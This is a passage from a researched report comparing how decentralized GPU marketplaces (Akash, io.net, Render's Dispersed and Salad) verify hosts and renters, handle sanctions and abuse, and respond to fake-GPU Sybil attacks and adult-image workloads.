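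The host must also publish an organization name, a website, an email address, a Discord username, a country and a city, and state whether the machines are in a data center, an office or a home. Reviewers check that the host belongs to Akash's Discord server. The published checklist doesn't require a passport or a company registration, or explain how a reviewer would confirm the organization or the city. Vast.ai, by contrast, requires owners' government IDs before it gives a data center its "secure cloud" label. An Akash audit gives renters fairly good evidence of what a machine could do on the day of the test, and a working way to contact its operator.

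Other Akash pages make the audit sound more thorough. *Providers & Leases* refers to "security audits", although the published procedure mainly tests capacity and configuration. *Architectural Overview* claims that hosts don't report their own hardware because independent auditors verify it, but that can be true only of hosts who have passed an audit.

Akash's *AEP-86*, a proposal to replace the whole arrangement, is more critical. It objects that a host is either audited or not, with nothing in between to show how deep the check went, and that the work depends on a few people. It proposes five levels, numbered so that zero is the best:

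| Level | What a host would have to show |
|---|---|
| 4, Permissionless | Registration on the chain and a reachable machine |
| 3, Identified | Officially signed software, and an operator linked to a business registration, a web domain or a digital credential |
| 2, Verified | Tested hardware and location, at least 30 days of uptime and a bond in AKT; a web domain no longer suffices as identity |
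| 1, Established | About 90 days at 99 percent uptime, repeated tests and a larger bond |
| 0, Trusted | A business registration, an on-site inspection by outsiders and the largest bond |

Level 3 would be the first level at which Akash's protocol recorded that someone had checked a host's identity. The check could still be weak, because control of a web domain may not reveal the person behind it. Auditors would need token holders' approval and would have to post their own bonds. If two auditors placed the same host more than one level apart, the chain would void the conflicting findings and freeze the bonds.

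The proposal would also set deadlines for hosts to answer messages. For a serious incident, including a security breach, a person would have to respond within 72 hours at Level 3 and within one hour at Level 0. This could help someone whose computers were under attack from a rented machine. However, *AEP-86* would leave unverified hosts on the network at Level 4, and its levels don't cover renters, who would remain as anonymous as they are now.

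### Homenode and the home computer

A standalone host has to run Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines, and few owners of a single gaming PC can do that. On February 25, Akash (2026) announced early access to Homenode, which removes this difficulty for owners of RTX 4090 and 5090 cards. The owner installs a separate operating system from a USB stick and boots the computer into what Akash calls a locked-down environment, while the normal system stays on another part of the disk.

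Akash has since widened the program. Its *Getting Started Guide* adds the RTX 3090 and the RTX Pro 6000, a professional card, and describes a Windows installer. The computer needs 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, far less than a standalone audit requires. The owner logs in to an Akash account, and the installer generates a key for the new machine.

Overclock Labs has more control over machines on Homenode, its service for home GPUs, than over an ordinary host. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, last updated on February 18, require a name, an email address, a password and a wallet address. Under these terms, home GPUs reach renters through "a regional Akash Cluster", so a home machine seems to join a larger host rather than bid alone. Akash deducts a 30 percent fee and estimates that an RTX 5090 rented out 80 percent of the time at $0.55 an hour would earn its owner $2,698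 a year after the fee. The company can close accounts, remove machines and stop payments without notice, for example if it suspects that an owner has misrepresented the hardware.

Homenode's *Privacy Policy*, also dated February 18, 2026, covers internet addresses, location, device identifiers and hardware details. It also covers "compliance data", which may include a postal address and telephone number for access to certain features, but it doesn't mention government ID. The policy allows the company to give information to public authorities. Under the policy as written, the owner of one gaming PC at home gives Overclock Labs more information than the blockchain requires from a data center that registers by itself.

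The terms include a sanctions clause in which each owner declares that they are not a citizen of, resident in or connecting from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, or certain occupied regions of Ukraine, and that they are not on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people. The clause relies on the owner's declaration and doesn't describe how Overclock Labs would verify it. The company does hold information, including names, internet addresses and wallets, that it could compare with official lists.

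Homenode's locked-down system is meant to keep the owner from seeing jobs that an ordinary host could read. This protects renters but makes the owner less able to notice abuse, which leaves Overclock Labs better placed to act. The owner can still unplug the computer.

### Who can refuse or stop a renter

A host can decline to bid, close a lease, or limit itself to renters it knows. Akash's *Reserved Instances* describes a whitelist for the last option, but the list covers the host's entire operation and takes manual work, including direct contact between the host and the renter. It would suit a host with a few regular customers better than one that wanted to serve the public and exclude a handful of people.

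Hosts have had few tools for judging the jobs themselves. Murty (2024), in *Provider Content Moderation*, proposed software to check workloads against a shared database of known offensive applications, sorted by region, which each host could adapt to its own policy. He wanted to help hosts protect their companies and brands. The proposal was still a draft when Akash last updated it in July 2025, with completion estimated for December 31, 2026. The database would presumably catch familiar programs more easily than private code.

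A refusal by one host matters more when there are few others. In *Akash Network*, their ClusterMAX review, Nanos, Nishball and Patel counted a "supposed" 64 active hosts and waited hours without receiving bids for either gaming cards or newer chips. Nothing in their account suggests that hosts turned them away because of who they were. If scarce hardware were available from only a few hosts, as it might be, those hosts would have some power over who could rent it. But they would have to agree on whom to exclude, and Akash has no shared blocklist that binds them.

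Overclock Labs can refuse a customer at the Console. It can presumably also close the running deployments of managed accounts, since its servers sign those accounts' transactions. It has no such control over a lease that a renter signed with a private wallet, even if the renter used Console Air, which the company's developers maintain.

About 100 validators run Akash's current blockchain by checking transactions and adding blocks. One validator who left out a renter's transactions would only delay them until another validator's turn. Token holders could, in principle, approve new software that rejected certain wallets, and validators would then have to install it. That process would be too slow to stop a job in progress, since Akash's latest major vote lasted a week and a lease can start in minutes. Whether sanctions law can reach software with no operator is a separate legal question.

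An abuse complaint would probably start as it does on Vast.ai, with a message to the internet provider or data center behind the host. Unlike a Vast.ai host, the Akash host can then look up the renter's wallet on the chain, find its other leases and warn the hosts involved, many of whom publish an email address. If the renter came through the Console, the host can also alert Overclock Labs, which should be able to match the wallet to an account. If the renter used a private wallet, the other hosts can close their leases, but the renter can return with a new wallet with no history.

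Cases of abuse on Akash with a documented complaint and outcome are hard to find. This is weak evidence that abuse is rare, because victims would see the host's internet address and might never learn that Akash was involved. The public record shows that a host closed a lease, but the entry can look much the same whether the host was stopping a criminal or repairing a machine.

### The vote to move to Solana

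Akash runs its own blockchain, built with a set of tools called Cosmos. Its token holders have voted to begin moving to Solana, a larger blockchain that many projects share. Daodu (2026) reports in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* that Proposal 346 passed with 97.3 percent support and a turnout of 69.4 percent. Voting ran from October 26 to November 2, 2026, with about 60 million AKT in favor and about 796,000 against. The network counts tokens, not people, so these figures don't show how many holders took part.

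Cost is one argument for the move. Akash now has to pay the validators of its own chain. On Solana, it expects its whole marketplace to pay about 0.075 SOL a day in fees, roughly $7 at the price Daodu gives.

The vote approved only the first stage, which concerns the AKT token. Holders will be able to exchange each AKT for one on Solana through a one-way portal that stays open for two years. When Daodu wrote on November 3, Akash expected to launch the new token within two to three weeks of the vote if two independent audits were complete. Moving the marketplace needs a separate proposal, which has no timetable. The plan includes a test network with at least 25 hosts for at least six weeks, followed by a 14-day rehearsal.

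The first stage adds no identity check for renters or hosts. It could create a new way to block a wallet, because Solana's standard token format lets an issuer appoint an account that can freeze balances. If the new AKT had such an account, whoever controlled it could stop a wallet from spending the token, and wouldn't need to know the owner's name or see the job.

The second stage could matter more, depending on how Akash designs it. A Solana program may have a key that lets its holder change the program's rules, and the holder could add a check that applied to every lease. Token holders would also have to decide what to do about host verification, because *AEP-86* specifies its five levels as a Cosmos module, which developers would need to rebuild for Solana.

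## io.net and the problem of false GPUs

Hosts on Vast.ai and Akash earn money when someone rents their machines. io.net also pays hosts for keeping idle machines available, which gives them a reason to list GPUs that don't exist. It pays in IO, its own token on the Solana blockchain. The crypto industry calls this kind of project a decentralized physical infrastructure network, or DePIN. Such projects use tokens to attract hardware before they have enough customers to pay for all of it.

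### Paying for idle machines

io.net calls these payments block rewards and explains them in its documentation, *Overview*, parts of which date from December 2025 or later. The first reward came on June 25, 2024. Every hour, the network releases a set amount of IO, with 95 percent going to GPUs and 5 percent to CPUs, a computer's general-purpose processors. The plan is to release 300 million IO over 20 years, on top of the 500 million issued at launch. The rate starts at 8 percent a year and falls every month. In the first month, this comes to about 4,600 IO an hour, or roughly 4,400 for GPUs.

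A fixed pool lets a cheat profit at the expense of honest hosts. Suppose 12,000 identical GPUs share the 4,400 IO equally, so each earns about 0.37 IO an hour. If someone adds 108,000 imaginary GPUs, they collect 90 percent of the pool without buying any hardware. Each real GPU then earns only about 0.037 IO an hour, and honest hosts may leave.

This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants to gain rewards or influence. Here the false participants are machines, so checking passports would only partly help. A passport could show that two accounts belong to the same person, but one person may honestly own a thousand GPUs. Someone with a genuine passport may also claim a thousand GPUs and own only two.

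According to InvestingCube's *FLock and Io.net Partner on “Proof of AI” for Decentralized Compute Verification*, cheaters commonly deceive decentralized GPU networks by exaggerating their hardware. On Vast.ai, a fake GPU would earn nothing until a customer rented it, and the customer would soon notice. An idle machine on io.net has no customer to notice a fake, so the network has to check whether the machine is real.

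io.net changed its payments on June 11, 2026. As it announced in *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal* (2026), it now pegs hosts' payouts to a dollar value, because hosts tend to leave when a token's price falls. It also destroys at least half of the revenue that remains after paying them. The announcement doesn't specify what an idle machine earns under the new system. If every eligible machine receives a set sum, a false GPU would cost the network money directly, as well as diluting other hosts' rewards.

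### The incident of April 2024

The best-known case of false GPUs on io.net came before the IO token launched. The company had raised $30 million the previous month at a $1 billion valuation, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. io.net was running a rewards program for early hosts, who expected an airdrop, a free distribution of the new tokens.

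On April 18, io.net stressed that it would exclude virtual GPUs, which software presents as physical cards. At about the same time, the company saw "an enormous spike of ~1.8M fake GPUs" trying to connect. Ahmad Shadid, its founder and then chief executive, gave that figure in a post-mortem on X, quoted in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Other executives published reports of an attack on April 25, while Shadid's post, dated April 28, called it the April 27 incident. The dates probably differ because the attempts and countermeasures lasted several days.

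Protos reports that some people cheated by selling virtualized GPUs, and others by using leaked user IDs to place fake machines on io.net's explorer, the public website that lists the network's hardware. Virtualized GPUs could help a host claim rewards. The fake machines certainly inflated the public count, but it's less clear that they could earn anyone tokens.

| Reported number | What it counted |
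|---|---|
| About 1.8 million | Fake GPUs that tried to connect |
| 500,000 to 600,000 | Machines or connections that the network showed before the cleanup |
| 120,000 | Machines that io.net's tests first identified as verified |
| About 12,000 | GPUs that io.net finally accepted as real, active and usable in a cluster |
| About 10,000 | Active GPU connections just after the security update |

The security update also cut off real machines, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), a report in Chinese, so not all of the difference between the second number and the last should be counted as fraud. Hosts had to restart and update their software, and until they did, their GPUs couldn't reach the service that recorded uptime. The update happened to coincide with the snapshot of the network for the first round of rewards, which hurt some honest hosts.

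The fall from 120,000 to 12,000 reveals more about the checks. Some of the missing 108,000 may have been real GPUs that were inactive or unsuitable for a cluster. But Protos reports that cheats had gamed the count of "verified" GPUs too, so even that label was unreliable.

Customers probably used too little of the network to expose the false machines. Io.net's strategy chief, known only by the pseudonym Hushky, defended the network by saying that it served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If he meant GPU hours, customers were using at most about 1 percent of even the real GPUs' time, since 12,000 GPUs running for a 30-day month would supply 8.64 million hours.

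These numbers all come from io.net, and nobody independent appears to have counted the GPUs. Before Shadid's post, Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive with a fraud conviction, had pointed out apparent discrepancies in the number available. Hushky hinted that Shkreli had ulterior motives, calling io.net "collateral damage in a personal situation" in reply to a post that claimed Shkreli might soon launch a competing product. Shadid's final figure largely supported the doubts about the public count, but it doesn't show whether outsiders caused the whole problem, as the company maintained, or how long io.net had known that its numbers were too high.

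Shadid said the company had spent 120 hours expelling the attackers and had added several security patches and a new security model. ABMedia also mentions an added firewall. He said the infrastructure was fully operational again, although GPU supply might stay low while partners reconnected, and promised a second rewards program from May 1 to May 30. Later that year, io.net planned stricter hardware tests, deposits that cheaters could lose, and KYC checks for enterprise hosts to help stop false hardware.

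### How io.net tests a machine

A new host creates an account by signing in through Google, Apple, X or Worldcoin, according to io.net's undated *Device Onboarding*. Worldcoin lets a user show that they are a distinct human without giving a name, but a host can choose another login. The host then connects the machine and waits 12 hours.

The next test is what io.net calls proof of work. The machine must find a number that produces a certain pattern when put through a formula, such as a result that begins with a set number of zeros. The only practical method is to try many numbers. If the result had to begin with 30 binary zeros, the machine would need about a billion attempts on average, while io.net could check the answer with one calculation. A machine much slower than its owner claims should run out of time.

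Two GPU models may solve the puzzle at similar rates, so speed alone isn't enough to identify a GPU. *Proof of Work*, also undated, explains that io.net's system therefore checks that the device has the amount of video memory its owner reported. A machine that passes gets a blue "verified" mark, and a failure can disqualify it from rewards and from being hired. io.net also makes the test logs available, and hosts can search them for their own device's errors.

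The tests run every hour and may occupy the machine for up to 15 minutes. io.net admits that a correctly configured device may occasionally time out, and that Windows computers with more than three GPUs are very likely to fail. An honest host can therefore lose rewards because of a technical fault. io.net doesn't run the puzzle on a machine that a customer has hired, but it can still test whether the machine is online.

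To qualify for a block reward, a device must have had good uptime for the past five hours. Shortly before the hour ends, io.net tests its uptime and computing again. The device also needs an acceptable internet connection and must be of a type that currently earns rewards. io.net stopped rewarding Threadrippers, a line of powerful AMD processors, on July 5 (it doesn't give the year), after reports that malicious actors had tried to insert them into the rewards system. This protected the rewards pool, but it also meant that people with real Threadrippers could no longer earn rewards from them.

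### The deposit a host can lose

A host must also stake tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit. Under the undated rules in *IO Staking*, which io.net says may change, the minimum is 200 IO per card. Cards with higher earning multipliers require more:

stake = number of GPUs × the larger of 1 and the earning multiplier × 200 IO

In io.net's example, an H100 has a multiplier of 10, so a machine with eight of them needs a deposit of 8 × 10 × 200 = 16,000 IO. A host who exaggerates the quality of a card therefore has to risk more tokens. Four gaming cards with a multiplier of 0.25 need 800 IO, because the minimum of 200 IO per card still applies. This deposit is four times as large as the H100s' relative to the cards' earning multiplier, which makes it more expensive to claim large numbers of cheap cards that don't exist.

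io.net can take part of the stake, a penalty called slashing, if a host fakes hardware, compromises data or provides poor service. Accrued rewards are also at risk. The host has a month to contest the decision, and io.net's support staff will present the technical evidence. If the host loses or doesn't appeal, the network destroys the tokens. A host who wants to leave must wait 14 days to withdraw the stake, which gives io.net some time to discover a problem.

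How well this deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught and the share of the stake at risk, neither of which io.net specifies in its staking rules. It also depends on the price of the IO token, because the staking rules set deposits in IO, while io.net has pegged payouts to dollars since June 2026. If those rules still apply and the token's price halves, a cheat stands to lose half as much in dollars while the possible payout stays the same.

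For customers who rent confidential virtual machines, io.net offers a stronger test of the hardware. NVIDIA builds a unique identity into each GPU that supports confidential computing, and the customer can run NVIDIA's software to check that identity and the GPU's firmware. An imaginary card couldn't produce the right signatures. io.net claims that the verification "cannot be forged or bypassed", which seems too confident given the physical attacks on protected memory that researchers disclosed in 2025. io.net acknowledges in the same documentation that the test doesn't check the host's operating system or the physical security of the data center. The test only works on GPUs that support confidential computing, so it can't replace the hourly puzzle for gaming cards.

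### What the host's tests reveal about its owner

| Check | Evidence about the machine | What it leaves unknown about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Almost none | Whether the login account is in a real name |
| Puzzle and memory test | It computes fast enough and has the reported memory | Who owns or controls it |
| Uptime record | It stays connected | Whether the same person runs other machines under different accounts |
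| Stake | No direct evidence, but a false claim puts tokens at risk | Whose money bought the tokens |
| NVIDIA attestation | The GPU is genuine and its firmware is unmodified | Who can physically reach the machine |

io.net's listed conditions for a block reward don't include a check of the owner's legal identity, but the owner does need a valid Solana wallet. io.net doesn't support payouts to exchange deposit addresses, because they can't interact with the blockchain program used to claim the tokens. Hosts must use a wallet whose keys they control, which needn't carry a name. They may have to identify themselves later if they sell the tokens through an exchange.

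Some hosts are companies that io.net knows. io.net says part of its supply comes from "verified partners", though it doesn't explain there what it verifies about them, and customers can filter virtual machines by supplier. The KYC checks it planned in 2024 would have covered enterprise hosts, but passing them isn't among the published conditions for a block reward. A company that supplies machines under a contract has presumably given its name, while the owner of one gaming PC may have given only a social media login and a wallet.

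### Who may rent

A renter can sign in with an account at Google, Apple, GitHub, Hugging Face, X or Worldcoin, or with a one-time password sent by email. The instructions don't mention an identity document. The renter chooses a GPU and a rental period, then pays with a card, prepaid credits, io.net's own token, IO, or USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. USDC payments carry a 2 percent fee, but IO payments don't. As on the other marketplaces, paying by card creates a bank record.

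Since October 1, 2025, customers who want an entire physical machine have had to contact io.net's sales team. Those who want confidential computing apply by email with their preferred GPU and "basic project details". Staff could use these conversations to ask who a customer is and what the job involves, but io.net's instructions for confidential machines don't list an identity check. The company can hardly avoid some identification of its largest customers. It must know who signed the $8 million contract it announced in June 2026, though it didn't name the customer publicly.

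io.net also lets AI agents rent machines through a service called Agent Cloud. The customer gives the agent an API key, a secret code linked to an io.net account, and the agent can then find and start machines. io.net can tell which account the key belongs to, but the key doesn't show whether a person approved a particular rental. In its June announcement, the company described a future in which agents "autonomously procure, deploy, and manage their own infrastructure". An identity check at signup would still reach the account holder in that case, while a check on each rental would need some way to reach a responsible person.

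io.net's *Privacy Policy* of September 14, 2023, which it may have replaced since, allows it to collect names, postal addresses, telephone numbers and job titles. It says users provide these details voluntarily, although some services may require them. The company may also record internet addresses and access times. It may disclose personal information without notice when it believes in good faith that the law requires this, or in urgent cases to protect someone's safety. An email address and a login history could therefore reach investigators even if io.net never learned the renter's name.

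### Sanctions and misuse

io.net's guides to signing up and deploying machines don't list restricted countries or prohibited uses. Companies usually put such rules in their terms of service, so their absence here is poor evidence that io.net has none. The documented steps from signup to a running machine also don't include a question about sanctions or the purpose of the job. io.net might still screen renters through location data, payment companies or internal checks that the guides wouldn't mention.

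io.net is in a better position than a single host to notice a large job. Its dashboard shows the processor, memory and GPU use of each rented device, and the company knows which account rented them. Connections to some machines also pass through io.net's own servers, because the host's computer opens a tunnel to them and the renter connects from the other side. On those machines, io.net could presumably cut off a renter without the host's help. Machines from partner companies may work differently, since they expose their ports directly to the internet.

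The records might be less complete than this arrangement suggests. An undated description of io.net's private network lists regular audits and network activity logs as future additions, and advertises hard-to-trace traffic as a privacy benefit. io.net says it wipes each device on its whole-machine service when a rental ends, which protects the customer's data but may destroy evidence before a complaint arrives. Confidential computing would also keep io.net from reading the job. The company lists "government subpoenas or data access requests" among the dangers of ordinary clouds, although encrypting a job doesn't hide the account or payment behind it.

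### Why the machines get more scrutiny than the customers

Every host seeking rewards faces hourly tests and may lose a deposit, while a renter mainly has to log in and pay. This difference makes commercial sense, because a false GPU takes money from honest hosts or from the network, and a customer who rents one may not come back. An anonymous renter who pays in advance brings in revenue. If that renter uses the machine to attack someone's website, the victim bears most of the harm, and the host may have to deal with complaints from its internet provider.

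The payment requirement does check renters, but only for whether they can pay. The card that Akash once required for its free trial was the same kind of check. Even the KYC checks that io.net planned for enterprise hosts were meant to keep out false hardware.

Software can test a GPU every hour for very little money, while confirming a person's identity requires documents, a company to examine them and somewhere safe to keep them. But cost is only part of the explanation. io.net also advertises its openness, promising a network where "anyone can access or supply GPU power" without depending on large technology companies, and an identity check would make that promise harder to keep. Many customers also have ordinary reasons to prefer giving a supplier less personal information.

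Unidentified renters do sometimes cost the operator money. If someone pays with a stolen card, the operator may have the payment reversed and owe a fee, so card customers can face fraud checks that crypto customers avoid. A fine for serving a sanctioned customer could cost far more than a few false GPUs, which would give io.net a financial reason to identify renters if it thought the authorities were likely to find out.

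## Render and Salad, where a company decides which jobs reach the hosts

On Vast.ai, Akash and io.net, a renter can run almost any program that fits in a container. Render started with a narrower service, in which hosts run rendering software that turns customers' 3D scenes into images. A Render host may not know who the customer is but knows what kind of work the machine is doing. Salad, which pays owners of gaming PCs, accepts a much wider range of jobs from business customers and has let its hosts opt out of one broad category of work.

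### From a 3D scene to finished frames

An animation can consist of thousands of still images, called frames, and a computer has to calculate how light falls in each one. OctaneRender, a program made by the software company OTOY, does this by tracing light as it bounces around the scene. According to Render Network's older manual, the program divides this calculation among thousands of GPU cores. Different machines can also work on different frames at once, which suits a marketplace of scattered GPUs.

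Render Network's *Upload ORBX Scene for Rendering* describes how an artist exports a finished scene as an ORBX file, OctaneRender's package format, and selects it on the network's website. The network also accepts scenes directly from Cinema 4D, a 3D program. Render Network advertises end-to-end encryption for these files, although a host's GPU presumably has to work on the decrypted scene. It recommends opening the package in the desktop version of OctaneRender before uploading it, because a missing element could mean paying for a second render.

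The artist then chooses a tier. Render Network's *Select Render Tier* lists Economy, Standard and Performance, which differ in speed, security and price. Prices are per OctaneBench hour. OctaneBench is OTOY's test for scoring graphics cards, and a card with a score of 400 does 400 OctaneBench hours of work in one hour. In the Economy tier, that costs €0.60:

price = OctaneBench hours ÷ 400 × €0.60

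An animation that needs 10,000 OctaneBench hours would therefore cost €15. According to Render Network's website, up to 25 machines can work on an Economy job at once. If each scored 400, they could finish this one in about an hour, while a single card would take 25 hours at the same rendering price. Using more machines costs slightly more overall because the network also charges 0.09 credits for each gigabyte it sends to each machine. Sending a 1 GB scene to 25 machines adds 2.25 credits.

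The network assigns the frames to hosts, whose software includes a version of OctaneRender. In an older guide, Render Network warns hosts that they lose reputation if they disconnect before finishing their frames, and that the network may quarantine a machine after too many failures. Reputation also affects earnings. Under the older rules in Render Network's manual, hosts earned more per unit of work in the higher tier, and they built the record they needed to reach it by completing cheap jobs.

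Artists with unreleased films may want to know more about a host than its success rate. Render Network's *RENDER Pricing of Compute Work* listed a "Trusted" tier as not yet released. The current price list has no Trusted tier, but it lists a future Enterprise tier.

On Render Network, the artist who ordered a job approves the finished frames. This can catch a host who returns a blank frame, but it does nothing about an artist who orders an illegal image.

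### What a scene file rules out

A host's machine opens the scene file and returns pictures, so the customer has no ordinary way to use the machine to send spam, attack a website or train a language model. Hosts can avoid these kinds of abuse without judging a stranger's honesty or inspecting the job, even if a dishonest customer has passed an identity check.

This protection depends on the rendering software working as intended. Any program that opens strangers' files can have security flaws, and a serious one could let a file do more than describe a scene. The format also doesn't limit what the picture shows, so the software would render an unlawful sexual image like any other.

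OTOY has the most influence over this limit because it makes the renderer. Its founder and chief executive, Jules Urbach, conceived the network in 2009, and it opened to the public on April 27, 2020, according to Render Network's documentation. OTOY's software still connects customers with hosts. The Render Network Foundation, a Cayman Islands organization that split off from OTOY in 2023, oversees governance and tries to increase the network's use. It has a board of directors, and RENDER token holders set hosts' rewards by voting on Render Network Proposals.

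These proposals can also add new services. After RNP-019 and RNP-021 were approved, the Foundation launched and expanded a general computing service that does not require a scene file.

### How far Dispersed removes the limit

The Foundation has renamed the new service from the Render Compute Network to Dispersed. According to its *Secure, On-Demand Compute for AI Jobs*, Dispersed accepts any workload that "requires a GPU and runs in a container", including training AI models, running AI agents and simulating physical systems. Dispersed can therefore run about as wide a range of jobs as Vast.ai, while the original network still renders scenes.

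An artist named Altun uses Dispersed and the Render Network to make a digital sculpture from a Bitcoin block every day. Dispersed says its machines build the shape in Houdini, a 3D program, and the Render Network renders the frames. The work used to take 35 hours and now takes 15 minutes. Altun estimates that each sculpture costs a few cents on Dispersed, compared with about $8 on an ordinary cloud. These figures are promotional, but the project shows how a strict limit on jobs can exclude harmless work. A network that accepts only finished scenes can't build the shape in Houdini, even though doing so is as harmless as rendering it.

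Hosts take on more risk under the new arrangement. Jobs run in containers, but Dispersed's *Quick Start Guide for Node Operators* warns that a job can reach anything the host's computer can, on its disk or over the network. It strongly recommends putting the machine on an isolated network. Without one, a stranger's program might reach other devices in the host's home.

The rules for renters do little to restore the old limit. Renters may use a host's machine only for "Compute Jobs", which the terms define as a wide array of general and AI-related tasks. The terms also ban illegal use, but honest customers would avoid it anyway, and hosts would have trouble detecting it.

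### Identity checks on Dispersed

Dispersed asks ordinary renters for more personal information than Vast.ai, Akash or io.net does. Its renter terms, which took effect on May 21 (Dispersed, 2026), require everyone to provide their full legal name, email address, nationality and home address. The Foundation may also ask for government ID, proof of address or company registration documents, and may suspend renters who don't supply them.

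A typed name and address are weak evidence of identity by themselves, so the strength of the check depends largely on how often the Foundation asks for documents, which the terms leave to its discretion. The terms also require a valid payment method on file. A bank card may help confirm a name, but the terms allow gift cards too.

The host terms of Dispersed (2026), in effect since May 6, require similar details and a date of birth. The Foundation must also approve each machine from a waitlist. According to Render Network's *Render Compute Network GPU Compute Node Waitlist FAQ*, the application includes a benchmark and an internet speed test, and the requirements include 64 GB of memory and 2 TB of storage. Dispersed accepted hosts only in the United States and Canada until May 21, when Dispersed (2026) announced that it was opening applications worldwide, which makes hosts' documents and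 addresses harder to check.

In its separate terms for renters and hosts, the Foundation promises each group "reasonable efforts" to conduct identity and background checks on the other before admitting them. Both documents also include a disclaimer that the network doesn't claim to have vetted the other group, some of whom may be "bad actors". The clauses are compatible because a promise to try doesn't guarantee the result, but a host deciding whether to let strangers' programs onto a computer would be wise to give more weight to the disclaimer.

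Both documents require users to obey sanctions and export-control laws, including rules on supplying AI computing power to sanctioned places. These clauses make renters and hosts responsible for complying. They don't describe any screening by the Foundation, although it collects renters' and hosts' names, nationalities and addresses.

### What a Dispersed host can do about abuse

The host terms make hosts responsible for monitoring "all access, usage patterns, and activities" by customers on their machines, but forbid them to capture a job's data, processes or network traffic, or to try to access job data at all. A host could probably watch power use and the amount of traffic without breaking these restrictions, but those measurements would rarely reveal what a job was for. Dispersed also advertises that customers' systems are "not monitored, logged, or compromised", which is hard to reconcile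 with hosts' duty to monitor them.

The rules on stopping a job are also inconsistent. The renter terms let a host suspend a renter immediately on suspicion of misuse, but under the host terms, a host who fails to complete a job receives nothing for it and loses reputation, with no stated exception for suspected abuse. The Foundation can also end a job, and must then notify the renter by email and refund the money if it had no cause. A host who suspects abuse would therefore do better to persuade the Foundation to end the job, if it responds quickly enough.

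Hosts also carry much of the legal risk. They must cover losses and legal costs that the Foundation, OTOY and others incur because of what renters do on the hosts' machines, including hacking. Renters make a similar promise to hosts, but a host would struggle to collect from a renter nobody can find, which is one reason a host might care about the Foundation's identity checks.

### Salad and the images of 2024

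A renter's legal name can also be that of a company with many customers of its own. Dispersed's host terms allow for this by counting people who reach the network through another company's service as renters. Press coverage of Salad in 2024 illustrates why this matters.

Salad's business customers supply containers, and the company distributes them among gaming PCs whose owners aren't using their GPUs. The owners earn credit they can exchange for gift cards, PayPal balances and game items such as Fortnite skins. In April 2024, Emanuel Maiberg reported for 404 Media that some of the machines were generating sexual images (*Gamers Are Renting Their Idle GPUs to Generate AI Porn*).

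Salad's website told hosts that some jobs might produce "images, text, or video of a mature nature". But when Maiberg signed up, the software had already opted his computer in to these jobs, and he had to choose manual settings to see the option to refuse. The hardware writer Andy Edser repeated the setup for PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* and found the same default, which he considered easy to miss.

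Moderators on Salad's Discord server said the opposite, that adult jobs were off unless a host turned them on. Two journalists' own installations are better evidence, though the default may have varied by country. The moderators also said hosts couldn't turn on adult jobs where pornography is illegal.

Hosts who left the setting on couldn't see what their machines produced. Salad said it isolated the jobs from Windows and wiped all their data when they finished. This kept hosts from finding the images on their computers, but they could agree only to a category of jobs and couldn't review individual ones. PC Gamer pointed out that many hosts may have generated such images without knowing they had agreed to it, and objected to paying for the work with rewards for games that children often play.

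According to the moderators, Salad counted every image made with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, as adult content, so hosts who opted out of sexual images also had to give up landscapes and product pictures. Salad acknowledged that these hosts might earn a little less at times. Maiberg suggested that Salad might have labeled all the images as adult to be safe because it couldn't see what its customers generated. The company acknowledged his request for comment but didn't answer specific questions, including why it used this definition.

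### A customer Salad knew by name

One of Salad's customers was Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models and use them to make pictures. Civitai confirmed to 404 Media that Salad handled part of its image generation, depending on demand. The relationship was public. When Salad's chief executive, Bob Miles, announced in March 2024 that the company was supplying just over a million GPU hours a month, Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, replied that he was "happy to be a big part of this". Salad already knew who Maier was, so it would have learned nothing useful by checking his ID.

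404 Media had reported that Civitai made it easy to create sexual images of real people without their consent. It found no evidence that Salad's machines had produced such images, but considered it possible because Civitai had few protections against them when it was a Salad customer. Civitai later added filters, which 404 Media could get past until April 8, 2024. Neither company would say how many images Salad was generating for Civitai.

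Another supplier, the cloud company OctoML, had already dropped Civitai. It did so after 404 Media reported in December 2023 that OctoML believed it had generated images for Civitai's users that "could be categorized as child pornography". Because OctoML knew who its customer was, it could end all of Civitai's jobs at once, but only after someone had noticed the images. The decision temporarily disrupted Civitai's service and led it to look for other suppliers.

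A supplier can learn something about a customer's users without inspecting containers. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analyzes 14 months of public requests on Bounties, a Civitai feature that lets users pay one another to produce content. The study doesn't connect those requests to Salad's machines, but a supplier that read a customer's public pages before signing a contract might learn more about likely misuse than it would from the customer's registration documents.

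The 2024 articles don't describe how Salad vetted its business customers or what its acceptable-use rules prohibited, and they establish the default setting only for that spring. Salad said at the time that it didn't plan to make adult-content companies "the core of our business model", but a host couldn't rely on that as a ban.

Salad has since planned a test in which it will run some real customer workloads on Golem, a permissionless computing network, according to MEXC's *Bagaimana Golem Network Dapat Mengubah Model Bisnis GPU Cloud Salad*, an Indonesian article on a crypto exchange's website. The test could further separate customers from hosts. Salad would still know its business customers, but Golem's hosts would need their own way to refuse categories of job to have the choice that Salad's hosts had in 2024.

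### Limiting the job or identifying the customer

Render's scene files and a conventional identity check protect against different problems:

| Problem | Accepting only scene files | Identifying the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A renter attacks other computers | Prevents it, unless the renderer has a serious flaw | May deter the renter and helps investigators afterward |
| A renter trains a prohibited AI model | Prevents it | Shows who is responsible, if someone notices the training |
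| A sanctioned person rents GPUs | Doesn't help | Can prevent it, if the operator checks names against official lists |
| A renter orders an unlawful image | Doesn't help | Can help investigators trace the order |
| A customer's user orders an unlawful image | Doesn't help | Identifies the company but may not identify the user |

Limiting the type of job works before any harm occurs, without anyone having to detect misuse. It takes little effort to apply because the same software handles every file, and hosts learn what they are agreeing to without having to read each job. The main drawback for operators is that they turn away lawful work. The Foundation evidently saw enough demand for other computing to build Dispersed, even though it gave up the protection that scene files had provided.

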